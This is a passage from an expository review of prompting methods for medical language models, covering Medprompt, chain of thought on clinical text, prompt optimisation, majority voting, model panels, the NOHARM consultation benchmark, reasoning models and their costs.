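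Most of the gains above come from exams with one right answer per question. Chai and Zomorrodi instead tested Medprompt on a sequence of clinical decisions, using 36 cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. They tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash with its built-in reasoning switched off, and Llama 3.3 70B. At each stage, the model received the patient's history and examination along with the correct answers to the earlier stages. They included three examples in the prompts and took a vote over three shuffled copies of each question.

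| Task | Cases before the split | Result with Medprompt |
|---|---|---|
| Differential diagnosis | 36 | GPT-4o fell from 71.1% to 56.0%; Gemini also fell markedly |
| Essential immediate steps | 10 | No uniform gain, and very few cases |
| Choice of diagnostic tests | 21 | GPT-4o rose from 30.8% to 50.7%, Llama by 17.9 points, Gemini by 13.5 |
| Final diagnosis | 33 | Not tested, because plain prompts were already almost perfect |
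| Treatment | 31 | Declines for most models, marked for Llama |

Medprompt helped most on the task that was hardest with a plain prompt. Chai and Zomorrodi suggest that its structure helps when the model lacks a good strategy, while on other tasks the long prompt and rigid steps may distract the model from the details of the case. They did not test this explanation. Another possibility is that reasoning towards a single conclusion suits an exam question but not a differential diagnosis, where the model should keep considering several conditions.

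These results are less certain than the size of the changes suggests. Setting aside the exemplars left about 15 cases for diagnostic tests and about 25 for differential diagnosis, and few of the comparisons were statistically significant. The main score is the share of correct options that the model selected, so a model can raise it by selecting more options. The split may also have lowered Medprompt's scores by filling the test set with a disproportionate number of cases where step-by-step reasoning had already failed. Cases that a model solved with such reasoning could become exemplars, while those it failed went into the test set.

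Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger study, *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding*, testing 95 models on 87 tasks in nine languages. The tasks used real health records, case reports and online consultations, and included classifying notes, extracting diagnoses or events, and answering questions about a text. For each task, they used one prompt for the answer alone and another for step-by-step reasoning followed by the answer.

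Chain of thought lowered the average score of 82 of the 95 models. GPT-4o fell from 44.2 to 40.7 on a 100-point scale, and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 44.8 to 43.3. Weaker models generally lost more. Of the 13 models that improved, 10 gained less than a point, and the largest gain was 2.2 points. Wu and colleagues rewrote both prompts four ways for each task, repeated the test on four models and got the same result, so the wording of the prompts probably didn't cause the drop.

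The losses were larger where the reasoning was longer. GPT-4o's relative loss grew from roughly 5% on the items with the shortest reasoning to about 15% on those with the longest. Harder items also tend to have longer reasoning, so this doesn't prove that length causes the errors. Losses were smaller when the reasoning stayed close to the medical concepts in the patient's text. Numbers, units and abbreviations such as "plt" for platelet count were more common in reasoning chains that ended in a wrong answer. An expert who reviewed some of the chains found that the model had sometimes treated a past illness as a current one.

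In most of these tasks, the answer is in the text or follows closely from it, so the model mainly needs to read accurately. Every extra sentence it writes is another chance to add something the record doesn't contain. InstructGPT's 13-point drop on PubMedQA fits this pattern, because that benchmark also supplies the evidence. For extracting facts from notes, a prompt that asks only for the answer is a better starting point than one that asks for reasoning.

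Wu and colleagues did not test exemplars or voting, which might have reduced the losses. Many users also want to see the reasoning so that a doctor can check it. But Wu and colleagues cite evidence that a plausible chain of reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer. A doctor can check whether its statements are true, but shouldn't treat its fluency as a sign that the answer is right.

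### Automatic prompt optimisation

Since the best prompt depends on the model and the task, several groups now use software to search for it. The user supplies a set of examples, a way to score the output and a draft prompt. The software proposes changes, tests them on the examples and keeps those that raise the score.

*STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) describes two common optimisers. MIPROv2 searches over instructions and sets of examples together. It builds a statistical model of which combinations are likely to score well, so it needs far fewer trials than testing every combination would. GEPA gives a language model the current instruction along with recent failures, their scores and written feedback, and the model proposes a revised instruction.

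*Importance of Prompt Optimisation for Error Detection in Medical Notes* (2026) used GEPA to optimise prompts for detecting whether a clinical note contains a mistake. GPT-5 with the optimised prompt was 78.5% accurate, compared with 73.7% for MediFact, an earlier specialised system, but some of that difference may come from GPT-5 being a newer model. GEPA also improved the results of most of the models tested over their own starting prompts, which is better evidence that the optimisation helped. The gains were mostly larger on notes from a second source, which the optimiser had never used, than on new notes from the first. This is evidence against simple overfitting, although some very small models did seem to overfit.

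The optimised prompts help explain the gain. The starting prompt had led models to flag too many correct notes. The new prompts included instructions to accept reasonable variations in practice, as well as medical facts, such as which bacteria to expect in an infection of the heart lining. Part of the improvement may therefore come from these facts, and the rest from a clearer definition of what counts as an error.

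An optimiser improves only what the score measures. In one step, *Neural at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (2026) turned a patient's message into a short question for a clinician, with a score weighted 60% on meaning, 25% on keeping key medical terms and 15% on the question's structure. *Asking the Right Questions* (2025) used another model to grade draft templates for referring patients to specialists, deducting marks for missing items and excessive length. Without the length penalty, an optimiser could have raised the score by making every template longer. When a model does the grading, clinicians need to check some of its grades, or the score may rise without any real improvement.

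Optimisers also often send examples to a large model on a company's servers, which is a problem for health records. Chuang, Mody and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Prompting Small Language Models for Privacy-Sensitive Clinical Information Extraction*, avoided this by having small models write their own prompts on local machines to find 19 kinds of information in dental notes. For each kind, a model wrote 20 candidate prompts, checked and revised each for up to five rounds, and usually kept the best three. The 200 notes used to develop the prompts were separate from the 1,000 in the final test. Short descriptions of the target and worked examples improved the results, but showing the model its earlier mistakes helped only modestly. Such feedback is central to GEPA, so a hospital limited to a small local model may get more from careful definitions and good examples than from many rounds of automatic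 revision.

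## Asking several times and combining the answers

Even with a good prompt, a single run produces one chain of reasoning, which may contain a mistake that another run would avoid. Running the model several times and combining the results makes the final answer depend less on any one chain. The simplest method is a vote. In more complex methods, the model reads its own earlier answers, or several models correct one another.

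### Self-consistency and choice shuffling

Self-consistency applies the simple vote described earlier to chains of thought. Each run is independent, and only its final answer counts toward the vote. Singhal and colleagues used 11 runs per question for Med-PaLM 2.

The method works because a medical question often has several routes to the right answer. For the man with painful urination, one chain might start from the negative culture and another from the recent exposure, and both would end at chlamydia. Chains with reasoning errors are more likely to end at different answers. A single run draws one chain from the sum in the chain-of-thought formula, while 11 runs give a rough estimate of which answer has the highest probability.

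Randomness varies the reasoning, but the options stay in the same order in every run. Nori and colleagues therefore added choice shuffling, which reorders the options before each run to offset GPT-4's bias toward certain positions. The program records which letter stands for which option in each run and uses this to match each chosen letter to its option before counting the answers.

If a model rates chlamydia and lupus about equally likely, it may tend to pick whichever is listed first. When lupus is always first, five runs might all return lupus. Shuffling the options splits the votes, so even a slight preference for the right answer can decide the result. Nori and colleagues also say that shuffling makes the reasoning more varied than temperature alone does. The shuffled vote added about 2.2 points to Medprompt's MedQA score.

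### The arithmetic of a majority

Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability *p*, and its runs are independent. A majority of five is right if at least three runs are right:

P(majority right) = 10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵

The three terms are the probabilities of exactly three, four and five right answers, and the 10 and the 5 count the ways to choose which three or four of the five runs are right. For *p* = 0.8, the sum is 0.2048 + 0.4096 + 0.3277 = 0.942, so a majority vote over five answers that are each right 80% of the time is right 94.2% of the time.

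Real gains are much smaller, mainly because *p* isn't the same for every question. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of answering correctly on 90% of an exam's questions and a 20% chance on the other 10%. With one answer per question, it scores 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 20% = 87.5% on average. Five votes per question would raise the score to 98.4% if every question had that same 87.5% chance, but on this exam they raise it only to 90.5%.

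| Answers per question | Easy questions right | Hard questions right | Whole exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.0% | 20.0% | 87.5% |
| 3 | 99.3% | 10.4% | 90.4% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 5.8% | 90.5% |
| 11 | Over 99.9% | 1.2% | 90.1% |

Voting removes random errors but reinforces consistent ones. It corrects occasional mistakes on the easy questions, which the model usually gets right, but it also discards occasional correct answers on the hard questions, which the model usually gets wrong. In this example, eleven votes do slightly worse than five, and with unlimited votes the score would settle at 90%. The table slightly underestimates accuracy on the hard questions because it requires an outright majority. With four options, the right answer can win with two votes out of five if the other three votes each go to a different option.

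Published results show similarly small returns. After Singhal and colleagues improved the prompt, Med-PaLM 2 scored 79.8% on PubMedQA with a single run and 81.8% with a vote over 11 runs. The vote took 11 times as many calls and got ten more of the 500 questions right. *ClinicalAgents* (2026) describes a medical system built on GPT-5.2 and compares it with a plain vote. Going from three votes to seven raised the plain vote's average score by 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, at 2.4 times the cost.

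### Agreement as a warning sign

A five-to-nothing vote and a three-to-two vote may return the same letter, but the second suggests more doubt. A system can therefore send split votes to a doctor and let unanimous ones through.

The invented exam gives an idea of how well this might work. Assume that whenever the model is wrong on a question, it picks the same wrong option. All five runs then agree on about 73% of the questions, and 4.5% of those unanimous answers are wrong. On the remaining 27%, the majority answer is wrong 23% of the time. A doctor who checked only the split votes would read about a quarter of the answers and find two-thirds of the errors, but would miss the third that were unanimous.

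Unanimous answers can be common even when the stakes are high. Researchers led by Mount Sinai tested 20 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, on 601 clinical cases containing unsafe instructions. According to Market Business News' *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study*, all ten responses fell into the same category in 80.4% of matched groups of ten runs, while some of the other groups switched between safe and potentially harmful choices. Without a safety reminder in the prompt, the models made potentially harmful choices 16.6% of the time. A hospital using agreement as a filter should therefore measure the error rate among unanimous answers to its own questions before deciding which answers a doctor need not review.

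### Letting the model read its own answers

A vote throws away the reasoning. If four chains choose lupus and one points out that routine cultures miss chlamydia, the vote still returns lupus. Singhal and colleagues designed ensemble refinement to make use of the explanations as well. For each question, it works as follows:

1. Med-PaLM 2 writes 11 answers, each with an explanation.
2. The program adds all 11 to the original prompt and question, and the model writes a new explanation and answer.
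3. The model repeats the second step 33 times, with some randomness.
4. The program returns the most common of the 33 new answers.

This takes 44 calls per question, and 33 of them have to process a prompt that contains 11 explanations.

| Test | Five examples, one answer | Chain of thought, 11 votes | Ensemble refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 79.7% | 83.7% | 85.4% |
| MedMCQA | 71.3% | 71.5% | 72.3% |
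| PubMedQA | 79.2% | 74.0% | 75.0% |
| MMLU professional medicine | 95.2% | 93.4% | 92.3% |
| MMLU anatomy | 77.8% | 80.0% | 84.4% |

Refinement beat the plain vote on MedQA by 1.7 points, or about 22 questions. It also used four times as many calls, so the extra computation may account for some of the gain, and the totals alone can't rule out chance. On PubMedQA and professional medicine, both methods scored below a single answer. Chain of thought could have caused those drops, since both methods added it along with voting.

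Ensemble refinement can also handle free text. Two letters to a patient rarely match word for word, so a program can't find the most common answer by counting. A model can instead read several drafts and write a better one, although Singhal and colleagues tested the method only on multiple-choice questions because of the computation it requires.

Nori and colleagues propose two other replacements for a vote, also without testing them. One is to show the model all the drafts and have it choose. The other uses embeddings, the vectors that Medprompt uses to find similar exemplars, to return the draft that is closest to all the rest. If drafts A and B have a similarity of 0.9, A and C 0.7, and B and C 0.6, the program returns A because it has the highest average similarity to the other two (0.8).

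The draft closest to the others is the most typical, so choosing it is sensible if errors are rare and varied. But it can be a bad choice for a treatment plan, because the most valuable line may be a test that only one draft mentions. Keeping only the actions that most drafts share has the same drawback. A merged plan can keep the unusual suggestion, but then someone has to judge whether it is right.

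### Different models, similar mistakes

A consistent error in one model might not occur in another, so a vote among different models could correct mistakes that repeated runs of one model can't. The benefit depends on how often the models fail on the same questions. If two models each get a proportion *q* of the questions wrong, and their errors have correlation *ρ*, the proportion that both get wrong is

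*q*² + *ρq*(1 − *q*)

With *q* = 0.2 and no correlation, both models fail on 4% of the questions. With a correlation of 0.5, they both fail on 12%. With a correlation of 1, they fail on the same 20%, so the second model adds nothing.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found high correlations between models' errors. It measured how often two models chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions they both got wrong. Correlation was substantially higher between accurate models, and between models from the same developer or with the same underlying architecture. Some of this may be due to the questions, because one wrong option is often more tempting than the others, but the cause hardly matters for a vote. Choosing the three most accurate models therefore tends to select models that make the same mistakes.

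*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found the same problem outside medicine, in forecasts of 568 events by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, with a mean of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Averaging *n* equally accurate forecasters whose errors all have the same pairwise correlation *ρ* is equivalent to averaging *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones, so three models at 0.77 are equivalent to about 1.2. A surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction, so the correlation may well be lower for medical questions with known answers.

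A vote can also fail to help when the models differ in accuracy. Several weak models can outvote a strong one, and when the strong models make the same mistakes, the weak ones can correct little. Either problem could explain why Nananukul and Kejriwal's vote of twelve models did no better than the best single model on medical exam questions, but their result doesn't show which one did.

### Panels that review one another

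In a panel, the models exchange text instead of only casting votes. Typically, several copies of a model take different roles, each answers the case, and each revises its answer after reading the others. A moderator or a vote then decides the final answer. This exchange can correct a mistake that most members made at first, but it can also spread one member's mistake to the rest.

*TeamMedAgents* (2025) tested panels of agents that borrow practices from human teams, such as having a leader or building a shared picture of the case. With Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, panels typically scored 10 to 20 points above a single agent. The gains were smaller for frontier models. The full version needs 14 calls per question. In the second round, the agents still disagreed on 10.1% of questions with images but only 1.7% of text questions, so further discussion could have resolved little on the text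 questions.

Other panels use even more computation. *ConfAgents* (2025) compared five panels on MedQA with GPT-4o and recorded processing times from 9 to 70 seconds. Its own design was the fastest because it uses a statistical check to avoid unnecessary discussion. The slowest used 3.4 times as many tokens as the fastest. *MedAgentBoard* (2025), a comparison across several medical tasks, found that panels did not consistently beat the best single model at answering medical questions.

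### NOHARM: teams on real consultations

Exam questions allow only one choice, but a doctor managing a patient may need to order two tests, change a drug and arrange a follow-up visit. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark for advice on such decisions, called Numerous Options Harm Assessment for Risk in Medicine (NOHARM). They have since extended it with tests from 2026.

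Its 100 core cases come from electronic consultations at Stanford Health Care, in which a primary care doctor writes to a specialist about a patient and the specialist replies after reading the record. Wu and colleagues took ten cases from each of ten specialties and changed details that could identify a patient. Eight language models proposed good and bad actions for each case, and physicians condensed the proposals to 4,249 possible actions.

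Three board-certified physicians, at least two of them specialists, rated each action from 1 to 9. Leaving out an action rated 7 or above is an error of omission, and recommending one rated 3 or below is an error of commission. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe. For example, a good plan for a simple urinary infection might include a urine test, a standard antibiotic and advice on when to return. Prescribing opioids for the pain would be an error of commission.

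The model under test writes a free-text plan, and other models match it to the list of actions. Their matches agreed with physicians' judgments about as well as physicians agreed with one another. The main score is F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), where precision is the share of the model's recommendations that are appropriate and recall is the share of the appropriate actions that it includes. A model therefore can't score well by recommending everything or almost nothing. Both precision and recall give more weight to severe errors.

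The main comparison covered 20 recent language models and four clinical tools that use retrieval. Depending on the system, 2.9% to 24.6% of cases had at least one error that could cause severe harm. Recommending nothing could have caused such harm in 37% of cases. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors, and the clinical retrieval tools had the lowest error rates.

Wu and colleagues also combined three frontier models in different ways. In self-review, a model revised its own plan. In a chain, another model revised it. In a parallel team, several models wrote plans independently and one merged them. Teams did not always beat the best single model. The gains depended on a strong final reviewer, and a team assembled without regard to order or strength could do worse. Teams with models from different companies outperformed self-review by one company's models. Self-review also uses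 extra model calls, so extra computation alone is unlikely to explain that difference. Wu and colleagues suggest that models from different companies make partly different errors, which a reviewer can catch.

These teams didn't include the retrieval tools, which did best alone, so the result doesn't show whether adding a second model would improve those tools. In an earlier version of the study, the highest-scoring team combined an open-source model, a proprietary model and a retrieval tool. Teams' odds of reaching the top quarter for safety were 5.9 times those of single models. These figures don't carry over to the newer version, which used different models and scores.

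This task may be easier for teams of models than exams are. When most severe errors are omissions, a reviewer that is no better than the first model overall can still help by adding a missing test, whereas on a multiple-choice question it has to replace one answer with another. This could explain some of the difference from the exam results, although Wu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

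The harm figures describe what could happen if someone followed the plan as a complete consultation, and no patient was involved. The grader was strict and often counted an action as missing when the plan only implied it. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might add without being told. The raters worked mainly in academic hospitals, and the cases were mostly puzzling, non-urgent outpatient problems, so the rates may differ in emergency or inpatient care.

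In a randomised part of the study, 101 physicians each wrote plans for six cases, with different levels of access to AI. Access to GPT-5.4 improved their scores, but they still scored lower than leading models alone. They often left out the model's appropriate suggestions. A better combination of models would therefore help patients only to the extent that doctors act on the suggestions it adds.

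### The same budget for one model

A panel that makes 14 calls should be compared with a single model given the same amount of computation, which the model could use for longer reasoning or for more votes.

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) made such a comparison on non-medical questions that require linking several facts. With equal numbers of reasoning tokens, a single agent matched or beat the multi-agent systems. Tran and Kiela explain this partly by the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. An agent that sees only another agent's message can't get more information about the original question than the message contains, and a summary usually leaves something out. The argument assumes that a single agent makes full use of everything in its prompt. Tran and Kiela expect multi-agent systems to become more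 competitive when a single agent overlooks material, for example in a very long record.

The comparison also depends on the token budget. *PACE* (2026) reanalysed their results and found that debate between agents beat a single agent by 7.7 points at 100 reasoning tokens, but that limit cut off both systems' reasoning. The single agent led by 1.2 points at 500 tokens and by 2.3 to 3.5 points from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens.

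*Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) compared a team of agents with a single agent on a different set of non-medical tasks, giving both the same total number of model calls. The team's success rate was 1.5 points higher, which is well within chance (p = 0.80). In a second test, the team had two to three times as much computation as the single agent, and the two tied at 73.9%.

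However, *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) reported gains over self-consistency on MMLU-Pro, a harder general exam. With comparable computation, debate scored 1.3 points higher, and mixture-of-agents, in which successive layers of models build on earlier answers, scored 2.7 points higher. Having a model refine its own answer used more computation than plain chain of thought and lowered accuracy. Like NOHARM's results, this suggests that a second opinion is more useful when it comes from a different source.

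The closest medical comparison is in *ClinicalAgents*, whose system scored 0.511, while seven votes on the same base model scored about 0.458. The system used about 22% as many tokens as the vote. *ClinicalAgents* attributes the higher score to the system going back to the evidence and revising its conclusions. But the system's developers ran the test themselves, and the difference in tokens looks large because the vote repeated a fairly token-heavy procedure seven times.

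The equal-budget studies outside medicine don't settle whether a panel beats a single model on clinical plans, where adding a missing action matters so much. NOHARM compared its teams with the best single model but didn't give that model an equal budget. A hospital considering a panel can test this on its own cases by giving one strong model the same number of tokens as the panel. It can also try a single review from another company's model before paying for 14 calls.

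## Combining the prompting methods, and whether reasoning models still need them

Medprompt combines examples, written reasoning and voting, and calls one model five times per question. In 2023 it added 8.5 points to GPT-4's score on MedQA. A year later, a model trained to reason on its own did better with a plain prompt than GPT-4 had with Medprompt, and adding examples to the prompt lowered the newer model's score on most tests.

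### What each part of Medprompt added

Standard Medprompt gives GPT-4 the five examples most similar to the question, each with reasoning that GPT-4 wrote, and takes a vote over five runs with the answer choices shuffled. Microsoft's *Advances in run-time strategies for next-generation foundation models* reports the MedQA score after each method is added. The error counts below are calculated from those scores.

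| Prompt | Score | Gain in points | Wrong answers out of 1,273 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 81.7% | | 233 |
| Random exemplars added | 83.9% | 2.2 | 205 |
| Chain of thought added | 87.3% | 3.4 | 162 |
| Similar exemplars instead of random ones | 88.4% | 1.1 | 148 |
| Vote over five shuffled runs added | 90.2% | 1.8 | 125 |

The combined methods removed 108 of the 233 errors, or 46%. The benefit of choosing similar exemplars is the least certain, because a net gain of 14 questions could be luck. Voting gained 23 questions but took five times as many calls.

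Nori and colleagues attribute 2.2 points to the vote, but the last step in the table adds only 1.8. The 2.2 points match the rise from 88.4% to 90.6%, the score of the version with 20 exemplars and 11 runs, so some of that gain may come from the extra exemplars.

The gain attributed to each part also depends on the order in which the parts were added. Suppose a plain prompt scores 80%, reasoning alone 86%, voting alone 81%, and both together 89%. If reasoning is added first, it accounts for 6 points and voting for 3. If voting is added first, it accounts for 1 point and reasoning for 8. Voting alone adds little here because a model that writes only a letter tends to repeat the same one, whereas varied chains of reasoning can produce different answers to vote on. Two parts can also fix the same errors, in which case the gain is attributed to whichever was added first.

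Shapley values, a method from game theory, deal with this by averaging each part's gain over every possible order of adding the parts. In the example, reasoning gets 7 points and voting gets 2. The calculation requires a score for every combination of parts, up to 16 for four parts. Nori and colleagues did not test every combination, and they describe their figures as approximations.

### The baseline was an older GPT-4

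The 2023 paper compares Medprompt's 90.2% with 81.4% for GPT-4 given five examples. According to the 2024 follow-up by Nori and colleagues, Medprompt ran on GPT-4 Turbo, a version from November 2023. The follow-up attributes the 81.4% to the first release of GPT-4 in a footnote, although the column is labeled Turbo.

Judging by the scores, the footnote seems right. The first release scored 78.9% with no examples, while the step-by-step results start at 81.7%, presumably because they come from the newer version. If so, the version change added about 2.5 to 3 points, and Medprompt gained 6.3 points over a prompt with random examples. The rise from 81.4% to 90.2%, cited earlier as a gain within one model, probably comes partly from the version change.

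### Similar gains outside medicine

Only the exemplars in Medprompt are specific to medicine. Nori and colleagues also tested it on exams in electrical engineering, machine learning, philosophy, accounting, law and psychology, and on two sets of nursing questions. Medprompt added an average of 7.3 points over a plain prompt on these eight tests and 7.1 on the nine medical ones.

This suggests that Medprompt mostly helps GPT-4 answer exam questions in general, by showing it the format, letting it reason and averaging out occasional mistakes. The exemplars may still contribute some subject knowledge, since each field had its own set. The two nursing sets also weaken the comparison, because nursing exams test a good deal of medicine.

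### How reasoning moved into the weights

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason before it answers. In a typical version of this training, the model attempts problems with known answers and receives a reward when its final answer is right. Each weight update makes the rewarded chains of thought more probable. In the earlier formula, this changes p(*z* | *y*), the probability of each chain given the prompt, so that the model produces useful chains without an instruction to reason.

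OpenAI has not published the full procedure for o1-preview, but Nori and colleagues describe a related method, the Self-Taught Reasoner. A model writes reasoning for many questions, a filter keeps the reasoning that led to right answers, and developers fine-tune the model on that reasoning. Medprompt filters GPT-4's reasoning in the same way but puts it in the prompt instead of fine-tuning the model.

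In one small open model, an instruction to reason stopped helping once training had taught the model to reason. *Single Answer Is Not Enough* (Taveekitworachai, Pongjirapat et al., 2025) reports average scores over four medical multiple-choice tests. Adding the instruction raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 13.4% to 31.2%. AlphaMed, which other researchers made from the same model by reinforcement learning on medical questions, scored 40.5% without the instruction and 37.5% with it. Badly formatted answers probably lowered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score without the instruction and so inflated its gain, since a smaller Qwen2.5 model scored 29.6% without it.

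AlphaMed was trained on medical data, whereas o1-preview is a general model. Changing o1-preview's weights did replace much of the prompting, but OpenAI made that change once for all users and subjects. The model's success therefore doesn't show that a hospital should fine-tune a model on medical data.

### Medprompt's methods on o1-preview

The 2024 follow-up reports 96.0% for o1-preview on MedQA and labels the result zero-shot. Microsoft's more detailed results show that the plain prompt scored 94.9% and that reaching 96.0% took a vote over 15 runs. The headline scores for MedMCQA and a Japanese exam also match, within rounding, the scores from runs that combined a more detailed prompt with 15 votes. The 96.0% given at the start as the result of a simple prompt should therefore be 94.9%.

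The reasoning model with a plain prompt beat GPT-4 Turbo with Medprompt by 4.7 points, getting about 65 questions wrong instead of 125. Because both the model and the prompting method differ, we can't tell from this comparison how much of the gap comes from reinforcement learning.

The table shows how much each method changed o1-preview's score, in points.

| Test | Plain prompt | Five similar exemplars | Detailed prompt | 15 votes | Detailed prompt and 15 votes |
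|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 94.9% | −2.2 | +0.2 | +1.1 | +1.1 |
| MedMCQA | 81.4% | +1.2 | +0.9 | +2.0 | +2.6 |
| Medical parts of MMLU | 94.6% | −0.1 | +0.4 | +0.6 | +0.4 |
| Japanese licensing exam | 95.6% | +0.6 | +1.6 | +1.5 | +2.5 |
| US licensing sample exam | 94.0% | −0.3 | 0.0 | +2.0 | +0.9 |
| US licensing self-assessment | 91.8% | −0.6 | +0.4 | +1.3 | +1.4 |

Similar exemplars lowered the score on four of the six tests. Microsoft reports an average loss of 0.5 points, but this figure matches the average only when MedMCQA is left out. Over all six tests, the average loss is 0.2 points. The harm was clearest on MedQA, where the model answered about 28 fewer questions correctly with exemplars. Nori and colleagues suggest that several similar exemplars may have confused the model, and they cite OpenAI's advice that too much added context can lower performance.

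The detailed prompt, which named the subjects the exam covers, told the model to think thoroughly and asked for a single letter, helped slightly on most tests. Nori and colleagues also compared a prompt that described an emergency and demanded a quick answer with one that told the model to take as long as it needed. With the second prompt, the model reasoned more and scored higher on MedQA (95.1% versus 94.3%) and the Japanese exam (96.7% versus 95.3%), but slightly lower on MMLU (94.7% versus 94.9%). Reasoning models may therefore still respond to instructions about how much to reason, even when they don't need to be told to reason.

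Voting helped on every test, because o1-preview's answers still varied from run to run. Most of the gain came from the first few votes. On MedQA, five votes added 0.7 points and 15 added 1.1.

The Japanese exam is the best check against memorised questions because it took place in February 2024, after o1-preview's knowledge cutoff. Nori and colleagues kept 275 questions that had five options, one right answer and no image, and left them in Japanese. With the plain prompt, o1-preview scored 95.6%, well above the usual passing mark of about 80% and close to its MedQA score, so memorisation is unlikely to explain most of its performance. The test is small, though, and the rise to the headline 98.2% amounts to only seven questions.

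Medprompt still scored higher than o1-preview on one subject, the clinical knowledge part of MMLU (95.8% against 93.6%). The difference is only a handful of answers and could easily be due to chance.

### What the extra accuracy cost

At 2024 prices, o1-preview cost $15 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens, six times as much as GPT-4o. OpenAI charged for the model's hidden reasoning as output. The costs below are approximate, and some are rough readings from a chart.

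| Model and method | MedQA score | Cost of 1,273 questions | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with a few examples | About 88% | $5 | 0.4 cents |
| GPT-4o with Medprompt | About 92% | $50 | 4 cents |
| o1-preview with a plain prompt | 94.9% | $100 | 8 cents |
| GPT-4 Turbo with Medprompt | 90.2% | $200 | 16 cents |
| o1-preview with five votes | About 96% | $500 | 39 cents |

Moving from GPT-4o with a few examples to GPT-4o with Medprompt gained about 51 correct answers for $45 (roughly 90 cents each). Switching to o1-preview gained about 37 more for $50 ($1.35 each). Adding five votes to o1-preview then gained nine more for about $400 (around $45 each). For a difficult diagnosis, $45 may be worth paying to avoid an error, but users have to pay for the extra votes on every question because they don't know in advance which answers the votes will correct.

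In 2024, Microsoft recommended Medprompt for users on a budget. Prices have since fallen so far that this advice is out of date. In September 2026, Nananukul and Kejriwal gave every model the same plain prompt. GPT-5.6 Luna and Qwen 3.7 Plus both scored 94.7% on MedQA, about the same as o1-preview, and cost 0.29 and 0.19 cents per question across the study's four tests. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 94.0% on MedQA and cost about 0.03 cents per question. These prices are for models that companies host, so a hospital running a model on its own machines would have different costs.

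Even a small model can now match Medprompt's 2023 score. Qwen 3.5 9B scored 91.9% on MedQA at 0.09 cents per question. Its built-in reasoning mode added about 2.9 points across the four tests, judging from Nananukul and Kejriwal's two comparisons with a larger Qwen model. Reasoning took many tokens, and the model used more than twice as many as any other in the cost comparison.

### Reasoning instructions and votes since 2025

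OpenAI advises against telling its o1 models to reason step by step, and later results suggest this advice also applies to other models. When Taveekitworachai and colleagues added a reasoning instruction to medical multiple-choice questions, 12 of 15 existing models scored lower. The three that improved were all versions of Qwen2.5, a general model from before reasoning training became common.

Some of the losses look too large to come from medical mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 0.6 points, but Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 19.8. The instruction also required a tagged layout, so some answers may have failed on format alone. On open-ended versions of the questions, which another model graded, Flash lost only 1.7 points. The experiment gives little reason to add the instruction, but it doesn't show that reasoning itself lowers the score by 20 points.

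The newer evidence on voting is less direct. *MMedAgent-RL* (2025) reports that self-consistency improved GPT-4o by 1.6% on medical questions with images, but GPT-4o is not a reasoning model. In *RAR²* (2025), a medical system with retrieval became more accurate on MedQA as it sampled more chains of thought. Nananukul and Kejriwal tested votes among different models rather than repeated votes by a single model. The best committee of four scored 1.1 points more than the best single model, at 3.1 times the price. They picked that committee after seeing the answers, so a hospital choosing in advance should expect a smaller gain.

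Voting takes fewer runs if it stops early. *When Self-Consistency Hurts* (2026) describes several methods that stop sampling once the majority looks stable. For a five-run vote, the simplest method is to stop when one answer has three votes, since the remaining runs can't change the result. On the invented exam from the voting example, this takes an average of 3.2 runs instead of five and returns the same answers. However, the runs have to happen one after another instead of all at once, so the user waits longer.

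### What is still worth doing

For someone starting now, the choice of model matters more than any of these prompting methods. With the same prompt, the smaller models in Nananukul and Kejriwal's study scored between 67.5% and 94.0% on MedQA, a far larger difference than any gain from Medprompt. A small trial of several models should therefore come before any work on exemplars or voting.

A clear task description is the next thing to try, because it adds only a few lines of input. On exams it may gain less than a point, since the model needs no explanation of what an exam question requires. It can matter more in clinical work, where the prompt needs to define what counts as an error in a note or how urgent a case must be before the model recommends emergency care. If the model has a setting for how long to reason, that is also worth testing, although longer reasoning costs more.

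Voting makes sense for questions where a mistake would have serious consequences. Five runs of GPT-5.6 Luna would cost about 1.4 cents per question. Assuming five votes would help it as much as they helped o1-preview on MedQA, each additional right answer would cost about $1.60, compared with $45 in 2024. Voting can't fix some errors, however. All twelve models in the main comparison missed the same 107 of the 3,076 questions, and when Nananukul and Kejriwal had another model audit the answer key, it found problems with 65 of those 107.

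Exemplars are the hardest part of Medprompt to justify for a reasoning model. They require a bank of solved questions, lengthen every prompt and lowered o1-preview's score on most tests. But o1-preview dates from 2024, and the newer studies of reasoning models described here did not test exemplars. A hospital that needs an unusual output format could still try one or two exemplars and compare the results with those from a written description of the format, using the same questions. For a model without built-in reasoning, the full Medprompt method is still reasonable to test, but a small reasoning model with a plain prompt may now be cheaper and more accurate.

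## Building retrieval from clinical guidelines

Retrieval can supply a missing or updated recommendation only if the right text reaches the prompt, and often it doesn't. In *Evaluating Retrieval Augmented Generation-enhanced Large Language Models for Question Answering*, Vach, Gliem and colleagues (2025) tested four models on two German guidelines, one on stroke and one on narrowed neck arteries. They traced 50 wrong answers to their causes and found that the search had failed to deliver the necessary text in 40 cases, while the model had misread the text it was given in only eight.

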